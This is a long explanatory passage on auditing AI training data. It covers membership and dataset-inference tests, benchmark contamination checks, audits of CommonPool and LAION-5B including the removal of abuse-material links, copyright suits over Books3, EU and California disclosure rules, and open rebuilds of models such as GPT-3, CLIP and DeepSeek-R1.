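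Maini and colleagues proposed the method for language models. An author provides published passages and unpublished ones of the same kind. The tester calculates many membership scores for half of each group, learns which combination best separates them, and tries that combination on the other half. On Pythia, with about 1,000 passages, the method detected the training portion of every part of the Pile and gave no false alarms. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, though, which is a lenient standard for an accusation. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developer had not used the documents.)

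Later tests under less favourable conditions produced worse results. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on 25 models, mostly to check whether developers had trained on particular benchmarks. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct, counting inconclusive ones as failures. The method from 2024 gave the correct verdict in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, where a matched held-out portion exists. But it also wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Zarzecki and colleagues had used each benchmark's test portion for comparison, and the two portions may differ in difficulty or style.

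*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) suggested using a language model to generate the missing comparison group. In the 2026 trial, this method got only 12 of 32 verdicts right on samples of 2,000 documents, because the artificial text was too easy to tell from the real text. The number rose to 23 when the generator could learn from nearly the whole collection, but few benchmarks are large enough for that.

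### From a collection to a list of documents

A court or a regulator may want to know which documents a company used in training. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents a method that tests single documents, tests the whole collection, and lists suspicious documents while limiting the expected share that are wrongly listed.

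The method divides a long document into chunks and combines several membership scores for each one, using weights learned from documents whose status is known. It then converts each chunk's score into a p-value by ranking it among chunks from unseen documents. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks. A chunk with a p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with a p-value of 0.01 adds about 32, so a few telling passages can outweigh many uninformative ones. Finally, the method compares the document with *n* other unseen documents:

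p = (1 + number of unseen documents scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 unseen documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The researchers then use the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose the list from these p-values, keeping the expected share of false accusations on it to 10 per cent.

Three of the four case studies used models whose training data the researchers knew for certain.

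| Documents and model | Training | AUC for one document | Training documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Training documents listed when they made up half the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile, Pythia-6.9B | Original training | 0.755 | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Cosmopedia (synthetic web text), Pythia-2.8B | 10,000 documents, ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | Under a third |
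| HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers), Llama-3.2-3B | 89,732 records, two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | About 75% |

Of the three kinds of text, the scientific papers are the closest to the material in most copyright disputes, and they were the hardest to detect. If an auditor used the 1 per cent threshold on 1,000 papers, 100 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 16 papers and wrongly flag about 9, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. The stricter threshold avoids most of these mistakes but misses over 90 per cent of the papers used. Testing the whole collection worked far better. When half of the papers were training documents, this test detected a difference in about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a company had used its journals, even if it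 could identify only a few of the articles.

The other case study, on copyrighted books, is weaker evidence. It treats 105 books published by 2021 as probable training data and 60 published in 2023 as unseen, so the test may be detecting when a book was published rather than whether the model was trained on it, as happened with WikiMIA.

Niu and colleagues prove that their error limits hold if the unseen comparison documents are interchangeable with the unseen documents under suspicion. When they filled the medical comparison group with long answers, the share of false accusations rose above 10 per cent in collections with few training records. For a model whose data is secret, they suggest using texts published after the model's release as the unseen group and older public texts as the probable training data. This would reintroduce the difference in age between the groups unless the tester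 could correct for it, and Niu and colleagues list how to do so as an open question.

### Random strings as controls

Some documents contain effectively random strings, such as a hash (letters and digits that identify a file) in a page of computer code or a cryptocurrency address in a forum post. Any other string in the same format was just as likely to appear in that place, so anyone can produce a perfect comparison group for these strings.

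In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Rossi, Marek and colleagues developed a test for whether a model was trained on a suspect dataset. For each real identifier in the dataset, they generated 127 fake ones of the same type and ranked all 128 by how strongly the model's scores suggested it had been trained on them. If the model had not been trained on the dataset, the real identifier would be equally likely to land in any of the 128 places. If real identifiers rank near the top too often, the model was probably trained on them.

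Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models and OLMo-7B with 100 identifiers per dataset. All 31 tests on training data gave p-values of about 0.003 or less. The seven tests on unseen data gave values from 0.066 to 0.96, so none fell below the threshold of 0.01. Seven tests are too few to measure a false-positive rate as low as 1%. The better reason to trust the method is that the researchers know exactly how the fake strings relate to the real ones, which is rarely true of two groups of articles. The fakes still have to be right in every detail, and imperfect imitations, such as those with different capitalisation, produced false positives in the researchers' trials.

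Public training datasets contain thousands of such strings, but a novel or a newspaper archive may contain hardly any. For GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the researchers made controls by changing the numbers in each problem and recalculating the answer. After they trained a small Pythia model on 100 problems, the test gave a p-value of about 0.000002. This was a favourable case because they had trained the model on those problems themselves. A positive result shows that the strings were in the training data but doesn't always identify the source, because programmers may have copied a hash to many websites.

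### Models that generate sound

Musicians have the same problem as writers. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, December 2025) tested four open models, using each model's published training and test data as the seen and unseen groups. On single samples, no test had an AUC above 0.56 for AudioGen, FIGARO or AudioLDM2. AUCs reached 0.71 for TANGO, probably because its developers trained it on only about 46,000 clips.

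Dataset inference worked on all four models. It needed 20 samples for TANGO, 300 each for FIGARO and AudioLDM2, and about 900 for AudioGen. Proboszcz and colleagues think most of these models require more samples than an individual artist is likely to have, though a large media company would have enough. They ask developers to keep some material out of training so that outsiders have a valid comparison group.

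### What works when a model returns only text

All the membership and dataset tests described so far need log-probabilities for text the tester chooses or, for audio models, similar internal numbers. Most providers of closed models withhold these, so ordinary users can't run the tests. Maini and colleagues imagined that an arbiter such as a law-enforcement agency would get access and run the test for the author.

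A few methods need less information from the model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trains the suspect model further on part of a dataset and measures how much its output changes. The change tends to be larger if the model had seen the dataset before. This method needs only the model's text output, but it works only if the company sells further training of the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) trains reference models on the disputed dataset and uses them to assess the suspect model's output.

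*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers the example of a company that rewords an online clinic's conversations before training a model on them, to hide that it used them. A standard membership test then gave the wrong result. Low scores were supposed to indicate training data, but the clinic's conversations scored 0.411 on average, compared with 0.115 for ChatGPT-written conversations that the company had not used. The researchers' own method still worked after the rewording. It collects samples of the model's writing and checks whether they resemble the clinic's data in both meaning and word choice.

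Huang and colleagues tested medical and legal models deliberately specialised on one dataset, which leaves a much stronger trace than one publisher's articles among trillions of tokens. Their method also requires knowing how similar the output of a model that wasn't trained on that dataset would be, because a model trained on a different clinic's conversations might sound much the same.

Researchers have also recovered memorised text from deployed models, and a long exact match is more direct evidence than any of these scores.

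### Fresh and rewritten benchmark questions

Outsiders can check for contaminated benchmarks more easily, because some useful tests need only the model's answers. The simplest is to ask questions written after the model's training cut-off. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites researchers who did this with competition problems and found a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's results on medium and hard problems. Some benchmarks now routinely use new material. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) mentions LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which use recently released questions, and AntiLeak-Bench, which uses questions written about new facts.

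A model may score lower on new questions only because they are harder. To check, a tester can give both the old and new questions to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If its score falls as much as the newer model's, difficulty is the more likely explanation. This check depends on companies reporting their training cut-off dates accurately.

The other approach is to change questions that may have been in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports results on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions of those tasks from another benchmark, MaxxBench. The alterations changed what the program had to do or the starting code, and the tests and reference solutions were changed to match.

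| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |

Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they resemble the 13-point falls that other researchers found with new versions of GSM8K. They are good evidence that the original scores overstate how well the models handle similar work, but they don't prove that the original tasks were in the training data. A developer can get the same result by training on imitations of a benchmark, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing", and some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

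Changing only a question's wording gives a cleaner comparison because the paraphrase should be about as difficult as the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this with MMLU through an API. If a model's accuracy falls as the wording moves away from the original, the model was probably relying on familiar phrases. A model whose accuracy holds up may still have learned the answers from the original questions. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on unaltered ones.

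According to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, no method of detecting contamination is reliable across all its forms, all levels of access and all stages of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors report the kind of contamination they looked for, the access they had, their test's false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's cut-off.

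Once people stop trusting a benchmark, they usually move to another. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro. *TestJack* (2026) explains that both SWE-bench benchmarks take their tasks from existing public code, while DeepSWE's makers wrote 113 new ones from scratch. No model could have trained on those solutions before DeepSWE came out, but later models could. DeepSWE reached version 1.0 in June 2026, and by November two models were doing markedly worse on changed versions of its tasks.

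## Reading open training datasets directly

When a developer publishes its training data, people can search it for a text or picture without the statistical tests that secret data requires. But these datasets can be too large for people to read in full. CommonPool, a public collection of image links and captions, has 12.8 billion entries, and spending one second on each would take about 400 years. A *dataset audit* therefore combines automatic searches of many entries with human checks of a few.

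### How an audit works

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) investigated what personal information CommonPool contained and whether its makers' privacy measures worked. Because legal definitions of personal data differ, the researchers looked for anything that identified a person, such as a name or a face.

Auditors also need rules against counting the same data twice. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of a Swahili collection with 101,014 labelled items. Its makers assembled it from three collections the audit already covered, so counting it as well would have made the supply of Swahili data look about four times as large.

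Researchers must next choose whether to search the whole dataset or a sample. Hong and colleagues downloaded CommonPool's official small version, a random 0.1 per cent of the entries. They used one program to extract the text visible in each image and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. They also ran their own keyword searches. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so they checked by hand before counting anything. These checks could correct false alarms but not omissions, and the text searches, which were mostly in English, could have missed personal data in other languages.

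The audit found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, as well as captions that gave a person's full name along with their religion or sexual orientation. About 102,000 photographs carried a hidden location tag, and in a subsample of 5,000 of these, 28.6 per cent gave precise coordinates. For some legal questions, finding a single passport is enough, without estimating the total number.

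### From a sample to the whole dataset

Hong and colleagues estimated how many images showed the résumés of real people. Their keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could download. After they removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and images that weren't résumés, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés in which at least three details, such as a job title or a university, matched a public profile or news story.

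If auditors find *k* examples in a random sample of *n* entries from a dataset of *N*, and the examples are rare, the estimated total and its range are:

(N/n) × (k ± z√k)

Here N/n is 1,000 and √168 is about 13. For a single estimate with 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96, which gives a range of 143,000 to 193,000 around the estimate of 168,000. Hong and colleagues report 136,000 to 200,000, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2.5. They widened the range because they made several estimates, and each one added to the chance of an error.

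The range accounts only for random sampling error. The definition affects the estimate far more, since scaling up the 805 résumés that passed the first check would give about 805,000. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

Hong and colleagues used the same approach to test CommonPool's face blurring. The dataset includes the position of each face its makers' software detected, and the download program blurs those areas unless the user turns this off. The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It reported a face in 1,445 of them where the original software had found none. They checked these images by hand and confirmed human faces in 854. Most of the others were drawings, and the rest were mistakes.

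Scaling up the 854 gives about 109 million images with unblurred faces (range 100 to 119 million). Without the hand check, the estimate would have been 185 million. The true number may be higher than 119 million, since both programs may miss the same faces. But most of the missed faces were tiny and would be hard to recognise from the image alone.

### LAION-5B and its critics

The best-known audits concern LAION's datasets. In 2021 LAION published LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images from the web. Within months, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane and colleagues, 2021) reported that it included images and captions containing rape, pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. LAION-400M's successor, LAION-5B, was more than ten times as large. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) audited LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B and found hateful captions in both. It also cites an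 estimate that nearly 30 per cent of the English part consisted of duplicates.

Most of these studies covered part of a dataset or one kind of content. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people shown throughout the dataset, so researchers could compare the biases of models trained on it with the data.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He counted 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. Sampling would have been of little use for finding them, because a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset would have contained one validated entry on average, and none more than a third of the time.

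Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used two kinds of hash to compare images with databases of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when the image is resized or recompressed. He also used classifiers and searched for images that resembled known ones, which found new candidates for outside experts to verify. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse images. They reported the images' web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada.

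LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It says security researchers normally warn an organisation first, so that it can act before attackers learn of the weakness. The complaint is fair, because LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner. But Stanford's reports to the child-protection organisations were meant to deal with the images themselves, which stay online when LAION deletes a link. LAION also had some warning of the general risk. 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which its leaders discussed the possibility of collecting such material.

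### The cleaned version

LAION had saved hashes of the original images in early 2023, so it could compare them with lists of known abuse material without opening any suspect link. The lists came from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
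| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without overlaps | about 16 million | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had validated. It also removed entries whose captions contained suspicious keywords and whose images its software had rated almost certainly unsafe. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion entries.

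LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and says this refutes estimates of many thousands. The number of working links to known material may well be lower, because many of the links were probably dead. But 2,236 is not an upper bound on all abuse material in the dataset, because the lists contain only images that somebody had already reported, and cryptographic hashes miss altered copies. At least 1,400 of Stanford's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because websites had changed the files. The keyword filter probably removed some of what the hashes missed, but nobody can say how much.

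### Licences and withdrawn consent

Other auditors examine whether anyone had permission to use the data. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Nature Machine Intelligence, August 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for about 70 per cent of the datasets. By reading the original papers and web pages, the researchers reduced the share with no identified licence to about 30 per cent. Where the sites did list a licence, it was wrong more than half the time, and often more permissive than the one the dataset's creators had chosen.

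These were mostly collections for tuning a model, made by identifiable people who can choose a licence. Web crawls gather pages from millions of sites whose owners may never have considered AI training. Many owners state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the same initiative tracked these files and the terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that supplied three large public datasets, including one called C4. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had closed off about 5 per cent of C4's text, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4.

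Site owners can't withdraw data that others have already collected. CommonPool draws on web pages saved between 2014 and 2022, before many owners added rules about AI. Hong and colleagues also found that CommonPool's download program ignored robots.txt but respected "do not crawl" tags on individual images, so an owner who wanted to block it would have had to tag every image.

### Books3 and openly licensed data

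Books3 contributed more than any other open dataset to copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, compiled it in 2020 from about 197,000 books on a pirate site. EleutherAI included it in the Pile and listed it in the accompanying paper, and Meta also named it as a source in its first LLaMA paper. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified more than 170,000 of the titles for The Atlantic, and authors could then check whether their books were among them. A Danish anti-piracy group had the main host take the file down that summer.

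Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta in July 2023, citing the LLaMA paper. A judge ruled for Meta in 2025, finding that the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Later suits over Books3 named Bloomberg, Nvidia, Databricks and Apple, and one also named EleutherAI.

Books3, an open dataset, also gave authors grounds to sue Anthropic. Court papers then revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, most of them from two larger pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that covered books from the two larger libraries but not Books3.

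Some groups responded by building datasets they could defend in court. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It is about ten times the size of the original Pile. Common Corpus, led by the French company Pleias, contains about two trillion tokens.

These collections contain many old books, government documents, scientific papers and computer code, and comparatively little recent journalism or fiction. Their makers also have to watch for "licence laundering", in which somebody posts another person's work under an open licence. An open licence doesn't rule out privacy problems or abuse, since a freely licensed page can still give someone's home address. These datasets therefore need audits too, although a known list of sources makes auditing them easier.

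### Removing data without breaking replications

Researchers need the same data to repeat an experiment, but a dataset's custodian may have to remove some of it. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted anyone with a training set derived from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and that he urged websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION replied that science needs a shared reference dataset, because nobody can reproduce findings about models whose data is secret.

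Abuse images clearly have to be removed, and removing them has almost no effect on research, since the 2,236 links made up 0.00004 per cent of LAION-5B. The withdrawal was more disruptive, because researchers had no official copy for eight months. The broader filters also changed the dataset much more than the hash matching did, removing 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from a stricter one. Re-LAION-5B has about 320 million fewer entries than the original, which even the larger removal doesn't fully explain. Anyone comparing a model trained on the old list with one trained on the new needs a precise record of what changed.

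Researchers can remove links to known abuse material from an old copy of LAION-5B by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry missing from the new version. LAION recommends this method and says it doesn't reveal which links were illegal. Only about one in 29,000 of the 65 million removed entries matched known abuse material.

Copyright and privacy cases are harder. Books3 made up about an eighth of the Pile, so removing it changes what a model trained on the rest would learn. Personal data can also require judgement. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match as a precaution. That was reasonable for a few hundred links, but a custodian who accepted every request unchecked would let anyone edit a scientific record. One compromise is to publish dated versions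 with reasons for each change and keep lawful older versions under controlled access. LAION already asks people to state their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B.

Lists of links also decay on their own. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the images were no longer available, although every link had worked two years earlier. Some sites had closed, and others blocked the download program. Two laboratories that download the same dataset a year apart will therefore train on different pictures. A custodian could prevent this by storing the images, but would then be distributing other people's photographs.

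### The penalty for openness

LAION and EleutherAI drew criticism and legal trouble partly because they let people see what they had collected. A company that scraped the same websites in secret probably collected some of the same abuse images and résumés, but no outsider could count them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to hide their data to avoid legal risk. They reply that developers were already secretive. That is true of most large companies, but some small non-profits still publish their data and might stop.

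LAION argues that openness improves datasets because anyone can inspect them. Its own case supports this, since Thiel found material that LAION's filters had missed and LAION removed it. Everyone who uses the dataset benefits from such scrutiny, while the publisher bears most of the burden.

Keeping training data secret does not fully protect a developer from scrutiny. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a US court allowed authors who were suing OpenAI to inspect its training data. But such access requires a lawsuit and does not let the public search the data. An inspector who searches for exact phrases may also miss paraphrases and translations. Laws that require every developer to disclose something about its training data could reduce the disadvantage open developers face, if they ask for enough detail.

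### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

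The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to name the large public datasets they used and describe their crawlers, user data and AI-generated data. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, up to the top 10 per cent of all domains, though smaller companies may list fewer. Companies don't have to identify individual works or say how they mixed their sources, and they give the amount of data only in one of three very broad ranges. The Commission says these limits protect trade secrets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticises the ranges and says its proposal for exact figures was watered down.

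California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including their sources, approximate size and dates, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" or provide a way to enforce compliance. Shen and colleagues trace the vagueness to lobbying, during which legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and exact counts with ranges.

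### What companies have published

Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI had answered the California law with a short, general document and Google with one brief statement for all its generative AI services, though Google acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the law forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTS's *California's Data Transparency Law*.

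The European summaries of training content were slow to appear. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for them in January. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored these documents on up to 242 criteria, such as whether a required field was complete and clear. Apertus, a public Swiss model, scored 93 per cent for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 per cent.

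The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency* continues this work. By early December 2026 it listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to lack one. It gives separate grades for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Pleias received A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+.

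The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, not whether its answers are true or its data is open to inspection. Bria, an image company, scored well partly because it says it trains only on licensed data, and the template asks little about such data. The lab's description of specific omissions is more informative. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but did not say which of its dated versions, so outsiders do not know which version to search.

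According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It could order providers to correct their summaries, but auditors could answer few of their questions from even a perfect summary.

| Question | Published dataset | Complete EU summary | California summary |
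|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use my website? | Search for it | Only if it is among the largest sources | Usually no answer |
| Did the developer use my book? | Search for it | Perhaps, if a named public dataset contains it | No answer |
| How many images show identity documents? | Estimate from a sample | No answer | Only whether there is personal information |
| Were the test questions in the data? | Search for them | No answer, unless a named dataset contains them | No answer |

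### Access short of publication

Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data, which both laws require, from access to the data. Access could mean a service for checking whether a given document is in the dataset, a partial release, or the full dataset. A lookup service would let a novelist check for their own book, but it would not let someone count the passports in the dataset.

A company could release a small part of its training data and still allow a useful audit, since Hong and colleagues needed only 0.1 per cent of CommonPool for their estimates. The sample would have to be random and come from the data the company actually used, and outsiders can't currently check either. Shen and colleagues propose research on cryptographic methods that would let a developer commit to a dataset before training and later prove that it trained on nothing else. A sample could still miss very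 rare material, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B, so somebody would have to search the full dataset for it. A company could do this without publishing its data by checking it against child-protection organisations' hash lists, as LAION did.

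## Rebuilding models and results in the open

When a developer publishes its training code, checkpoints and data, outsiders can repeat some or all of the training and see whether they get the same result. Even without the code or data, they can try to build something equivalent from the developer's description.

### Three ways to repeat a result

A *rerun* uses the original code and data. If the result comes out the same, the published files are enough to produce it. But a rerun repeats any flaw in the method, so it can't show that the conclusion is right. Rerunning a benchmark test may cost a few cents, while retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars.

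A *rebuild* starts from a published description of a model. The builders write their own code, gather their own data and try to make a model that performs as well as the original. Success shows that the description contains everything that mattered for the result. Failure is harder to interpret, because the original authors may have left something out, or the builders may have made a mistake or lacked computing power.

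A *transfer test* checks whether a finding about one model holds for others. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on 500 mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Many researchers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, and rerunning their code would not have shown whether the results held for other models.

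### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

Since 2020, open-source groups have tried to rebuild several well-known models. Some of the rebuilds are about the same size as the original, so their scores can be compared directly.

| Original | Rebuild | Test | Original's score | Rebuild's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Finishing everyday passages (HellaSwag) | 62.8% | 55.8% |
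| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion | HellaSwag | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| CLIP, small | OpenCLIP, small | Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CLIP, large | OpenCLIP, large | ImageNet | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenR1-Distill-7B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the architecture, the training settings and the proportions of each data source for eight sizes of the model. It left out the code, the weights and the data, and did not explain what was in two book collections that supplied 16 per cent of the training mix. EleutherAI trained its models on the Pile instead. GPT-Neo performed well below the GPT-3 model of similar size, but GPT-J came close to its equivalent, so the undisclosed books were apparently not essential at that size. GPT-3 had no version the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.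 EleutherAI relied on donated computing and never trained a model as large as the full GPT-3, which had taken about twenty times as much computing as GPT-J.

BLOOM reached GPT-3's full size, but BigScience aimed to build a multilingual model. It trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, with only about 30 per cent of the data in English. BLOOM ranked below the original GPT-3 in Stanford's first HELM results, which were mostly for tests in English. BLOOM showed that a public collaboration could train a model of this size, but it was not much of a test of OpenAI's methods. Meta's OPT-175B, released to researchers two months earlier, was a closer copy of GPT-3. Meta also published a logbook of the crashes and restarts during training, which papers usually leave out.

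CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, matches pictures with captions. OpenAI published the weights but not the training code or the 400 million captioned images. The academics behind OpenCLIP wrote new code and trained their models on LAION-400M. Their small model almost equalled the original, but the large one was nearly 3 points worse. Later experiments found that extra scale improved OpenAI's models more at naming objects and the open models more at finding the picture that fits a caption. The architectures were the same, so the data probably caused the difference. OpenCLIP also depended partly on the original, because LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions.

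DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Its paper outlined the training but omitted the code, the data and many settings. Hugging Face began the Open-R1 project within days. The project's first goal was to repeat DeepSeek's *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. It published about 350,000 worked solutions and a model that roughly matched DeepSeek's small one, though it scored lower on MATH-500. Because R1 itself wrote those solutions, this result does not show how DeepSeek created R1's ability.

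The reinforcement learning that created R1's ability was harder to repeat. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried DeepSeek's method on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent on a mathematics contest with the same model, but the team's first attempt scored 30. The team reached 50 per cent after changing several details of the method, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted something important. Open-R1's own models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, compared with R1's 671 billion.

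### What fully open models make possible

A fully open model comes with the details that rebuilders otherwise have to guess. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, were an early example. Others include OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM, the Swiss Apertus and Marin, a project begun at Stanford. Such releases are uncommon. In September 2026 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, classed 14 of its 41 entries as reproducible and the other 27 as open-weight only.

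Researchers can search a fully open model's training data for the source of an answer. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the data, but the model may have learned the same thing from other texts. Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues studied whether models answer questions about a drug from knowledge of that drug or from the form of its name. According to Ai2, they traced the shortcut of relying on the name to Olmo 3's training data.

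Checkpoints let researchers follow how a model learns during training. In one study described by Ai2, mathematical skills tended to appear in roughly the order that schools teach them, with arithmetic before algebra, although most of the training data was in a jumbled order. Another team inserted new facts during Olmo's training to see how the model learned and forgot them. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five models for such work, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and checkpoints from throughout their training.

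Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint and change how it continues. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents an experimental family of language models with 386 checkpoints that anyone can resume, along with code to regenerate the order of the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with checkpoints for each stage of the tuning that follows the main training. Marin also publishes its unsuccessful experiments. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) describes a public map of more than 100 tuned versions of Marin's Snowball model, most of which got worse on at least some benchmarks.

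### Tracing social reasoning to its sources

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of Olmo 3's training data helped it reason about people's feelings and intentions. They needed access to that data, which Ai2 included in its *Olmo 3* release.

After removing duplicates, the dataset had about 1.26 billion documents. The researchers used software to sort most of them into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, which left 5.68 million. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks covering social reasoning, scientific reasoning, social-science knowledge and scientific knowledge.

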